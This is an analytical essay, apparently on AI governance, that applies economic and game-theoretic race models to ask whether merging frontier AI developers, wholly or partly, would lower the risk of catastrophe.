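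The 18 months and 75 percent for three racing labs are inputs to the model. Gan takes them, along with the number of companies, from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example" and stresses how uncertain they are. Gan then sets κ to the value at which three racing labs spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research. The model's results are the risks it calculates from these inputs for the other cases.

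The estimate of how much safety research reduces risk has a similar origin. AI Futures Project supposes that a system of outside risk assessments could lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats this as a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period. For the pause to lower the risk to 40 percent, a year of safety research has to cut the later cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49, since operating the existing system during the pause adds about 0.02. A different reading of the 40 percent would change the estimated value of a month of delay.

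Gan also assumes that labs use 50 percent of their compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this split with figures from Anthropic. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, and paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending. Real labs may therefore devote more than half of their compute to research. This would make little difference to the contest's share of the risk reduction, which stays between 90 and 92 percent when Gan sets capability research at 25 or 75 percent of compute, provided the contest is removed first.

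The level of danger matters much more. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the reduction if it is counted first, 20 percent if it is counted second, and 44 percent on average. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to make three labs spend more than half their compute on capability research, even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although not for a full-speed takeoff. So the claim that labs hurry mainly to win depends on AI being very dangerous, because even mild impatience can explain the pace if the danger is small.

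Holding safety effort fixed is another strong simplification. If every lab had to use 25 percent of its compute for safety, racing labs would put the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. The risk would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. Customers bring in no revenue in this model, so a lab loses nothing by abandoning them. A real lab that depends on sales would probably respond less strongly.

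The 69-month takeoff also depends on compute doubling every six months throughout. Over 69 months, compute grows nearly 3,000-fold, so by the end 0.06 percent of it is about 3.5 times the research compute a racing lab starts with. Because of this growth, labs under a common rule can almost stop capability research and still finish. If they bought fewer chips once research slowed, finishing with the same research share would take far longer. The precise figure therefore shouldn't be read as a recommendation for a merged project. The more robust result is that labs without rivals would go much more slowly if they were as patient as Gan assumes.

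### Why more labs race faster

Each additional lab strengthens both competitive reasons to hurry. It lowers the share of the total danger that each lab counts, and it adds another rival from whom to win the prize. With the size of the prize and the value of each lab's existing business held fixed, the model gives:

| Labs | V at which labs would stop speeding up | Capability research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
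|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Groups of four and five labs both reach the maximum research share. With 5 percent of compute reserved for safety, they have none left to speed up with. Going from five labs to four therefore doesn't change the risk here, while going from three to two lowers it by 22 points.

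Gan gives each new lab its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Gan also assumes that, at a given research share, the industry is equally dangerous however many labs it contains. This second assumption isolates the effect of competition, but it also means that closing a project does not by itself reduce the danger.

Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each project carries a fixed amount of danger of its own. Each lab then counts the same fraction of the danger it creates, however many labs there are, and adding labs no longer always makes each one go faster. In the calculated cases, total risk still rises with the number of labs because more projects can fail. With two labs, the risk would be about 56 percent, so in this example the new assumption hardly changes the effect of going from three labs to two.

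### What labs do when they share every finding

In Gan's ideal form of open source, labs publish every capability finding immediately and work from one shared frontier. The same calculation explains why they slow to the pace that a common rule would set. A lab that brings the frontier forward by a month gains r from the earlier reward but doesn't change its chance of winning. It also bears the whole increase in cumulative hazard, V, so it stops speeding up where V = r.

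A merged project whose divisions choose their own research budgets would have to share findings in the same way. Suppose three former rivals split the prize equally but keep separate frontiers, and each division still cares only about its own stake. The equal split ends the contest, but the hazard externality remains, so the risk is 12 percent. If they also pool every finding immediately, the risk falls to 6 percent. A division that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and if getting ahead still brings promotion or control, part of the contest returns. Forethought expects that some racing between teams could continue inside a single project.

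An owner who sets the pace for every division doesn't need this mechanism. Sharing findings would still make the divisions easier to control, because none could build up a hidden lead and then demand more resources to exploit it.

AI Futures Project also argues that publishing research discourages capability work, but for a different reason. A company pays for its own experiments, while its competitors share the benefits. Gan leaves out the cost of experiments. If separate labs had to pay it, each might wait for the others to do the research, and they could end up slower than under a common rule. A merged project with one budget gets the full benefit of its experiments, so it has no such reason to wait.

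### From a common rule to a merger

At n = 1, the formula nr + κ(n − 1)π reduces to r, the same stopping point as under a common rule. But going from three labs to one in Gan's model also removes two labs' chips, which a real merged project would keep, so the result doesn't show that a merger would lower the risk from 75 to 6 percent. Progress depends on the square root of compute, so tripling the compute raises the pace at any given research share by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

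The table below applies Gan's equations to one project with the compute of three labs, a case the paper does not calculate. It keeps the assumption that one project is as dangerous as three at the same pace.

| What the merged project does | Capability research share | Safety share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the labs' old budget shares | 50% | 5% | 12.5 months | 85% |
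| Keeps the old pace and gives the spare compute to customers | 17% | 5% | 18 months | 75% |
| Keeps the old pace and moves the spare compute to safety | 17% | 38% | 18 months | 35% |
| Chooses its best pace with the old safety share | 0.02% | 5% | 69 months | 6% |

A merger that ends the race but keeps the old budget shares is more dangerous than the race it replaces, because the merged project reaches dangerous AI almost six months sooner and with less safety knowledge. The project might keep the old shares if its managers set budgets by habit, or if its sponsors expected it to use all its chips.

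An owner free to choose the pace would avoid this outcome. Capability depends only on the total compute spent on research, so the merged project can follow any single lab's path while devoting a third as large a share of its compute to research. The best pace is the same as under a common rule, but pooling leaves more compute for other uses.

Unlike a common rule, pooling also lets the three labs stop duplicating each other's capability research. A merged project can keep the old 18-month pace, serve customers as before and still move a third of the combined compute from capability research to safety. In Gan's equations, this makes safety learning 1.9 times as fast and cuts the risk to 35 percent. The calculation probably overstates how easily a project could turn that much compute into useful safety research, though the equations do include diminishing returns.

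The factor of 1.7 is uncertain because Gan assumes the square root. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) finds that a compute elasticity of 0.2 fits five decades of AI research reasonably well, so tripling compute alone would raise research output by only about 25 percent. But a merger would also pool researchers, and labour has an elasticity of 0.8 in the same formula, so tripling both would triple output. The increase would be smaller if the partners' researchers partly repeated each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for such duplication, so doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Forethought adds that more bureaucracy and less innovation could offset some of the gain from pooled compute.

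The 85 percent risk also depends on how safety research responds to a larger pool of compute. In Gan's equations, safety learning depends on the share of compute a lab gives to safety, not the amount, so a merged project with a 5 percent safety share has three times the safety compute but no faster safety learning. If the extra chips helped as much as tripling the share would, safety learning would be 37 percent faster. The project would still finish in 12.5 months, but with a risk of about 74 percent, almost the same as in the original race.

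Closing projects could help further. If each of the three labs contributed a third of the danger and a merger eliminated two of those thirds, a merged project that kept the old budget shares would face a risk of 47 percent instead of 85. An owner choosing the best pace would then finish in 55 months instead of 69, because each month of delay would prevent less danger. Even so, the risk would be only about 4 percent.

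A merged project could also change its pace over time, whereas each lab in Gan's racing model keeps the same research share throughout. AI Futures Project points out that a constant limit on research compute adds most of its extra time while capabilities are relatively low, but extra time is most valuable later, when AI is more dangerous and can help with safety research. A merged project could move quickly at first and slow down near the end, which might achieve the same level of safety with less total delay.

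## Reasons to hurry that remain inside a single project

A merged project can choose its own pace, but its owner may still have reasons to hurry. If every developer has joined, there is no outsider to beat or fear, and enmity no longer matters because the partners share one payoff. The owner also bears the losses that rivals used to impose on each other.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how much that last change can matter. In his model, two developers race to deploy AGI, and a failed deployment ruins both. Each expects to suffer if the other fails, whether or not it deploys its own system, so the size of the ruin doesn't affect its decision about when to deploy. Both may therefore deploy even when they expect to lose by doing so. A single owner can avoid the ruin by waiting, so the size of the ruin does affect its decision.

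Even this owner accepts some risk. Suppose deployment costs 10 and has a 90 percent chance of success, and each of the two partners would lose 100 if it failed. The expected loss from failure is 20, which brings the total expected cost to 30, so the owner deploys if success is worth more than about 33 (30 / 0.9). Tan calls this decision-maker a social planner, but it counts only the two developers' losses.

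The table shows how a full merger affects each reason for hurrying in the 2013 model, Gan's three-lab model and the racing-or-pacing model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

| Reason to hurry | 2013 model | Three-lab model | Racing-or-pacing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a rival | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Ignoring rivals' losses | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Earlier or faster-growing rewards | Never included | Kept | Kept |
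| Ignoring harm to everyone else | Kept, but has no effect | Kept | Kept |
| Misjudging the danger | Never included | Never included | Never included |
| Competition between divisions | Never included | Never included, but the formula can describe it | Never included |

In the 2013 model, a sole team takes no risk, so ignoring outsiders has no effect. These models include prestige and scientific priority only as part of the prize.

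### Impatience

In Gan's model, a sole owner keeps slowing down as long as another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by more than the owner's monthly discount rate. At Gan's rate of 3 percent a year, this leads to a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. The stopping point determines the risk whatever the motive for stopping there, so his results for other cases also apply to less patient owners. An owner that discounted at 9 percent a year would accept a 12 percent risk, and one that discounted at 33 percent a year would accept a 33 percent risk.

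A commercial investor might well demand a return of 9 percent, so ordinary impatience could double the risk that Gan calculates for coordinated labs. But impatience could recreate the race only if the owner discounted at about 99 percent a year.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists several possible sources of impatience, including short-sightedness, limited rationality, and the fear of one's own death or of human extinction. A merger removes none of these, although it may change whose impatience counts. An owner who hopes that AI will cure a disease in time has a different reason to hurry from a manager with an annual target, but a discount rate does not distinguish between these reasons. Tan cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner that higher existential risk itself raises discount rates, which reduces investment in making the future safer.

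### When a joint owner would still race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an owner who is not unusually impatient can still have a reason to race, because profits grow with capability. As before, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and g is the speed of safety progress. If two equally advanced firms both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β a year, compared with g(α − β) if both keep to the pace of safety progress, which carries no danger.

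Let r be the annual discount rate and λ the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. For every dollar of current annual profit, the two paths are worth

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

A joint owner receives these amounts from both firms, so doubling them doesn't change which is larger. It prefers racing when

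λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. The formulas hold only if r exceeds α − β, since otherwise endless growth would have infinite value.

With invented rates of 6 percent for α, 2 percent for β and 10 percent for r, and with g at one half, the limit is 2 percent a year. The table shows the owner's total value, measured in years of one firm's current profit. It also includes a path on which the owner races with one firm and stops developing the other.

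| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | One races, the other stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 28.6 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| 2% a year | 25.0 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| 4% a year | 20.0 | 25.0 | 18.8 |

At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the owner of the merged project races, even though pacing would avoid all danger. If the hazard stays constant, the chance of disaster within 30 years is 26 percent. The merger makes no difference in this case because two separate firms would also race. Merging is sure to prevent a race only when the hazard is above 2 percent, and separate firms can get stuck in endless racing only when it is no higher than 3 percent.

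The condition for racing compares only the two paths on which the firms stay level. An owner might also advance them at different speeds, because each firm's progress takes profit from the other. Fudenberg and Koh note that combined profit is sometimes highest when one firm advances alone. With a discount rate of 8 percent instead of 10 and a hazard of 1 percent, the owner would close one project and race with the other. That is worth 42.4 years of profit, compared with 40 for racing with both and 33.3 for pacing with both.

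When the owner chooses only between the two level paths, impatience affects the choice only if the hazard rises as capabilities move further ahead of safety. The worst dangers then come later, and an impatient owner gives later dangers less weight, so racing becomes attractive in more cases.

### Harm to people outside the project

A joint owner in these models counts only its own lost profits as harm from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they also counted losses to society.

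In the example with a discount rate of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, suppose a disaster also harmed outsiders and the owner counted that harm as its own. Pacing would become the better choice once the harm exceeded 12.5 years of the project's profit at the time. For a project earning $100 billion a year, that is $1.25 trillion. If the owner valued a life at $10 million, a figure that *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses, it would slow down if a disaster would kill more than 125,000 people, and an existential disaster would kill many times that number.

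An owner can also ignore benefits to outsiders. Gan's joint payoff leaves out both the losses of people outside the labs and the gains of customers, who may want better AI sooner. Counting these effects would not always slow development, though it would in this example unless racing also brought outsiders large benefits.

The project's owners determine whose losses it takes into account. Shareholders bear part of the damage as citizens, but a company's accounts leave out the damage to everyone else. A state project might represent its own population and disregard foreigners. Adding owners can therefore make a merged project more careful, even after the last rival has joined.

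### What a social planner would choose

In economics, a social planner is an imaginary decision-maker who weighs the interests of everyone in society. Even without rivals, a planner may accept a risk of extinction in return for higher living standards.

Jones considers an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity for each year of use. He finds that society should keep using it as long as

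annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ annual growth

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. In the United States, he puts a year of life at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, a ratio of roughly 6. The left-hand side is then 6 percent, so using the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life becomes more valuable. The planner stops when the ratio reaches 10.

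How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion:

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the planner does not use the AI in any of the three cases. Jones invented both risk figures for illustration, and the results depend heavily on them.

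If an extra dollar were always worth the same, the ratio would be 1, and society would continue as long as growth exceeded the annual risk. Fudenberg and Koh's joint owner follows much the same rule, because it compares extra profit growth with the risk one for one. Jones's planner has a ratio of 6, so it requires six times as much growth to accept the same risk. Merging developers would not close this large gap between a profit-seeking owner and a planner.

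The planner has a stronger reason to want AI if it also lengthens lives. In a second version of the model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. With risk aversion at 2 and growth of 10 percent, society accepts a risk of up to 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, society accepts up to 29 percent. Without the health benefit, even unlimited wealth would raise the limit only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent. A profit-seeking owner would value longer lives only to the extent that people paid for them, so it could be less eager than the planner to adopt AI.

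These limits give a planner no reason to hurry, because the choice in the model is whether to use AI at all. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he gives no weight to future generations. A project that counted only its own losses would have less reason to spend that much.

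*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector decides when to adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. If harm appears, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a later one seem less likely, so it is best to adopt gradually.

One example assumes a 20 percent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because the possible damage grows with the technology's power, and some of it can't be undone.

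In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it could cause. In one example, a firm whose technology could cause damage worth four times its output acts as if the damage were only twice its output. Each sector has only one firm, so this haste doesn't come from a race, and merging AI developers would not remove it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each use by the expected damage that the firm ignores, or banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until more is known.

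### When the project misjudges the danger

In the models so far, the owners and planners know how dangerous the technology is. A real project could misjudge the danger and choose the wrong pace. In the earlier example, an owner that estimated the hazard at 1 percent when it was really 4 percent would race, even though pacing would serve it better.

Merging can reduce such mistakes by reducing the number of people who can act on one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each can launch a project alone and does so if its own estimate of the project's value is positive. If the project is in fact harmful, the launch depends on whoever is most optimistic. When each of n agents has an independent chance p of wrongly approving it,

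chance of a harmful launch = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five teams and a p of 10 percent, the chance is 41 percent, compared with 10 percent for one team. Ordinary errors in both directions are enough to cause this increase, even if no team is selfish or biased.

A merged project could do even better by pooling its members' estimates. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, averaging five estimates lowers the chance of a harmful launch from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls only to about 5 percent. If all five teams make exactly the same error, the chance is 10 percent whether they merge or not. Partners who rely on the same data and methods may therefore gain little from pooling their estimates.

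Separate teams can also correct for the problem without merging, by demanding a higher estimated value before they launch a project that others could launch too. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true values of projects and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1, and the best threshold for the estimated value is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. This correction requires every team to recognise the situation and show restraint, while a merged project needs only one decision.

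The project's decision rule also affects which mistakes it is likely to make. If each of the five partners has a veto, a harmful launch can happen only if all five wrongly approve it, which is very unlikely when their errors are independent. But if each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly opposing a safe launch, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse.

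Bostrom and colleagues propose discouraging people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that they themselves concede this remedy has a weak historical record. Past cases may be a poor guide to irreversible disasters, but they suggest that a lone dissenter is sometimes right.

A single project also has no rival to expose its errors. With several developers, one team's accident or decision to hold back can alert the others to a danger they have missed. The formula for the curse leaves out this benefit, so it probably overstates how much a merger improves judgment.

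### Competition between divisions

A merger ends the contest between companies, but the owner can recreate it between divisions by rewarding whichever delivers first. Gan's formula for the point at which racing labs stop speeding up, nr + κ(n − 1)π, gives a rough idea of the effect. The monthly discount rate is again r, and κ is how decisive the contest is.

Suppose a merged project has three divisions, each with its own compute and its own line of research. The reward for finishing first is a tenth of the project's value instead of half, so π is 0.1. The stopping point is then 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule and 8.25 percent in an open race. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests a catastrophe risk of about 28 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule and 75 percent in the race.

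Without any such reward, the risk would still be 12 percent, because each division ignores the danger it creates for the others. The risk would also be 12 percent if the owner kept the reward but made each division bear the full harm from the danger it adds. Removing the reward and making divisions bear that harm would return the risk to 6 percent, the level under a common rule.

Divisions may also fight over the prize after winning it together. In contest theory's standard lottery model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on the fight. Each of n equal sides then spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize. If three divisions have jointly won a prize worth 90, each spends 20 on fighting and can expect 10 after costs. If they had agreed to split the prize equally, each would have received 30.

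Expecting such a fight doesn't necessarily make the divisions hurry. If they would lose the same fraction of the prize in the fight whenever the AI arrives, the trade-off between speed and survival in Gan's payoffs doesn't change. They do have a reason to hurry if a division can win the fight by controlling the most advanced system, because the contest then begins while the AI is still under development. Lobbying for a larger share would waste money and staff time, but it wouldn't by itself speed up the research.

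## When a rival stays outside the merger

A partial merger ends the race only among its members. The merged team can set its own pace, but if it slows down too much, a less careful outsider may win. Whether the merger makes the world safer therefore depends partly on how outsiders respond.

### Five teams become two hostile blocs

Suppose five developers consolidate into two blocs, and the blocs are more hostile to each other than the five developers were, perhaps because governments have taken charge. With a capability range of 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

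| Field | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67.2% |
| Two blocs, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two blocs, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 66.7% |

Applying the basic model to this case, which is not a published result, suggests that doubling the enmity cancels most of the gain from having fewer teams. With public information, it cancels almost all of the gain, because having fewer teams doubles the average lead, but the doubled enmity means the leader needs twice the lead to be equally safe.

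Even these figures may be too favourable, because the formulas treat each bloc as no more capable on average than a single team. If one bloc instead unites three teams, the other unites two, and each is as capable as its best member, the blocs are more closely matched, with an average lead of only a quarter of a point. At an enmity of 1 and with public information, the chance of disaster is then 75 percent, which is worse than in the original race. On this assumption, consolidation helps only if enmity is below about 0.76.

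### How outsiders respond to a cautious bloc

A merged bloc might decide to slow down regardless of what its rivals do. Gan's model offers a rough analogy, in which one of three labs slows alone to the common-rule pace. The other two cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve.

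Most of that reduction comes from the lab that slows down, which accounted for a third of the danger and now accounts for very little. If its rivals had kept their old pace, the risk would still have fallen to 61 percent. The rivals also slow a little, because each now wins the prize about half the time rather than a third of the time and so has more to lose in a catastrophe.

Rivals may also respond by speeding up. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals' chances of winning rise towards one half, where a small lead makes the most difference. This gives them more reason to hurry, but they also have more to lose from a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to slow down. Gan shows that with n equal labs, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times a lab's ordinary business, and by speeding up if it is worth less. With three labs, the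 threshold is three times ordinary business. Gan's example assumes a prize of that value, so a very small slowdown by one lab has almost no effect on its rivals.

A larger bloc could lower the risk much more. If two of the three labs slowed to the common-rule pace, interpolating between Gan's results suggests that the outsider would cut its research share to about 4 percent and that the risk would fall to about 17 percent. The outsider would slow down because it would already be so likely to win that more speed would hardly improve its odds. But the bloc would have to accept that the outsider would probably win, and a government might refuse if the outsider were a hostile state. The calculation also leaves out the chips that the two labs could pool.

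### One Western project and China

The best-known real proposal for a partial merger would combine Western AGI developers into one project and leave China outside. Forethought analyses this proposal and finds that it would probably reduce racing inside the West, but could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Most of the arguments correspond to something in a race model:

| Argument | What changes in a race model |
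|---|---|
| Western developers stop racing each other | Fewer teams, and no enmity between the members |
| Pooled compute speeds up the project | The merged team's capability rises |
| Bureaucracy and reduced innovation slow it down | The merged team's capability falls |
| China centralises its own development in response | The outsider's capability rises |
| China tries to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan | The merged team's capability falls, and enmity probably rises |
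| One project is harder to steal from but a more tempting target | The outsider's capability may rise or fall |
| A project founded to beat China finds it politically harder to pause | Enmity rises |

An invented example shows how much the lead matters. Let the best Western team have a capability of 0.8, a second Western team 0.7 and China 0.5, with all capabilities public. Enmity is 0.2 between the Western teams and 1 between the West and China. Armstrong and colleagues use the same enmity for every pair, but we can apply their condition to each rival separately: a rival undercuts the leader if the leader's safety level is above ∆/e, the gap in capability divided by enmity. The second Western team would undercut the leader at safety levels above 0.5 (0.1/0.2) and China at levels above 0.3 (0.3/1), so the leader chooses 0.3.

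| What happens | Lead over China | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 0.3 | 70% |
| The Western teams merge, and pooling adds nothing | 0.3 | 70% |
| They merge, and pooling adds 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| They merge and gain 0.2, but China responds and gains 0.3 | 0.2 | 80% |

In this example, ending the race inside the West does not by itself lower the risk, because the leader was already cutting corners to stay ahead of China. If enmity between the Western teams were 0.5 instead of 0.2, their rivalry would be the greater danger, and a merger without any pooling would lower the risk from 80 to 70 percent.

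Forethought expects that centralising would probably intensify the race with China. It also doubts that having several Western developers would be as bad as an unrestrained race, since governments could regulate them and customers who want safe products might push them to compete on safety. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single project would be harmful overall, mainly because concentrating power could make a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely. The race models leave out this danger, since any success without a disaster counts as safe in them, whatever the winner does with its power.

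### What two-state models predict

If each side merges all its own developers, the race becomes a game between two states. Three recent models of such games give different results on whether fear of a disaster can stop the race.

Tan is the most pessimistic. In the earlier example based on his model, deployment costs 10 and succeeds 90 percent of the time, and each state loses 100 if it fails. A state would suffer from its rival's failure anyway, so it deploys once success is worth more than about 11 (10/0.9). But if it counts the expected loss from a failure, it breaks even only when success is worth about 22 (20/0.9). If each state lost 1,000 from a failure, the break-even value would rise to about 122, while the threshold for deploying would stay at about 11.

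Tan argues that the same thing happens with more than two players, so merging five developers into two would not solve the problem. Sharing the prize would solve it, because if the losing state were guaranteed a third of the value of success, neither state would deploy until success was worth about 33, which is also when a joint owner would deploy.

A merged bloc that considers itself more responsible than its rival may be especially quick to deploy. Suppose it believes that its own AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent. It expects deploying first to reduce its losses from a failure by 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if success had almost no other value.

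In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are more hopeful about fear as a deterrent. In their model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, a gain worth 18 (0.3 × 60). If acceleration also brings a shared loss of less than 18, both countries accelerate. If the loss is larger, normal development by both becomes an equilibrium, but mutual acceleration remains one. This is because the full loss occurs as soon as either country accelerates, so a country whose rival is accelerating gains nothing by holding back.

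Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. The RAND model describes a choice before the race starts, when restraint by both sides is still possible, while his own model describes states that are already racing and expect each other to deploy. On this reading, two blocs have a better chance of agreeing on restraint if they negotiate early.

In a version of the RAND model with repeated choices, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is another reason to start early. With a shared cost of 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 8 if AGI arrives. Countries also earn returns from ordinary AI progress in each round before then. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, normal development by both countries is an equilibrium when it earns a country at least 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has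 to be at least 8.

The third model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, is the most useful for studying a merger that creates a stronger bloc because it allows one state to be ahead. Each state either races or pauses to make its AI safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while pausing reduces a state's chance of winning. The table applies the model's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about the technology. If both states make the same choice, a state with a lead of 0.3 wins 82 percent of the time.

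| Cost of losing control (a safe win is worth 1) | States are level | One state leads by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses, the laggard races |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

If losing control is as bad as a safe win is good, two evenly matched states face no risk when they trust each other to pause and a 15 percent risk when they don't. If a merger puts one of them 0.3 ahead, the leader can pause, but the laggard gambles, much like the hostile laggards in the model of Stafford and colleagues. The laggard then wins about a third of the time, for an overall risk of about 5 percent. The larger lead therefore rules out both the 15 percent risk and the risk-free outcome. If losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the lead only helps, because the laggard is also too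 afraid to race.

### Whether developers would choose to join

These models take the blocs as given, but developers have to want to merge. In industrial economics, *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that a merger can reduce the merging firms' combined profits, even though it removes a competitor. Economists call this the merger paradox.

The paradox appears in markets where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Suppose five identical firms each earn 100, and two of them merge without lowering their costs. The merged firm produces less than its two parts did, which raises the price, but the outsiders respond by producing more. The partners' combined profit falls from 200 to 144, while each outsider's profit rises from 100 to 144. When m of n firms merge, they gain only if

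(n + 1)² > m(n − m + 2)²

With five firms, a merger of two or three loses money, a merger of four breaks even, and only a merger of all five is profitable. In *Horizontal Merger Paradox*, Dunaway (2017) finds that a merger is profitable only if it includes at least 80 percent of the firms, however many there are.

AI developers competing for a prize are closer to contestants than to producers of a standard good. Huck, Konrad and Müller (2000), in *Merger in Contests*, find that a merger between contestants can be profitable, depending on how many there are, how strongly effort decides the winner and how the contest is organised after the merger. In the standard lottery contest with a prize of 100, each of five equal sides expects a payoff of 4, net of effort. If two merge into one side, their combined payoff falls from 8 to 6.25, while each outsider's rises from 4 to 6.25. A merger of three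 also slightly lowers its members' combined payoff, but a merger of four raises it from 16 to 25.

The partners could also keep two separate entries and coordinate them. *Merger and Collusion in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2002) shows that whether this works better than a single entry depends on how the chance of winning responds to effort. If extra effort on one project brings diminishing returns, the partners can do better by keeping both open. That could be bad for safety, because a merger formed to win the race might then leave two dangerous projects running instead of closing one.

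Contests may still produce more mergers than ordinary markets. Kräkel and Sliwka (2002), in *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests*, find strictly more merging in contests when owners can shape their managers' incentives. The simple examples also leave out that merging AI developers could pool talent and chips, which could make them much more likely to win and leave outsiders worse off. When a merger hurts outsiders in this way, firms may merge even if it lowers their profits, because each fears that its potential partner will otherwise merge with a rival, as Fridolfsson and Stennek (2004) show in *Why Mergers Reduce Profits and Raise Share Prices*. This fear could bring AI developers together quickly, but it could just as easily produce two opposing blocs.

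### When the merger also lowers a shared danger

A merger that makes a catastrophe less likely brings its members a benefit that the classic paradox leaves out. Outsiders get the same benefit without giving anything up. Gan's payoffs can show both effects. Suppose each of three labs has an ordinary business worth 100, the prize is worth 300, and two labs merge into one lab with a single ordinary business and no extra chips. These are the expected payoffs, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe and the time until the reward arrives:

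| Situation | The two partners together | The outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 96 | 48 |
| Two labs race, with risk and speed unchanged | 60 | 60 |
| Two labs race at their new, slower pace | 110 | 110 |

If the merger changed neither the risk nor the speed, the partners would lose more than a third of their combined payoff. Their combined payoff instead rises by 14, only because the slower race lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. The outsider's payoff rises by 62. Each lab would therefore prefer that the other two merge, and all three may wait for the others to do so.

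The last outsider is also in a strong bargaining position. If all three labs merged, kept one ordinary business and slowed to the common-rule pace, the project would be worth about 317. An equal third would be about 106, less than the 110 the outsider gets by staying out. The other two could offer it more than a third, because even after giving it 110 they would have 207 left, compared with 110 if it stayed out. But if every lab expects the last one to join to get the best terms, none has much reason to join early.

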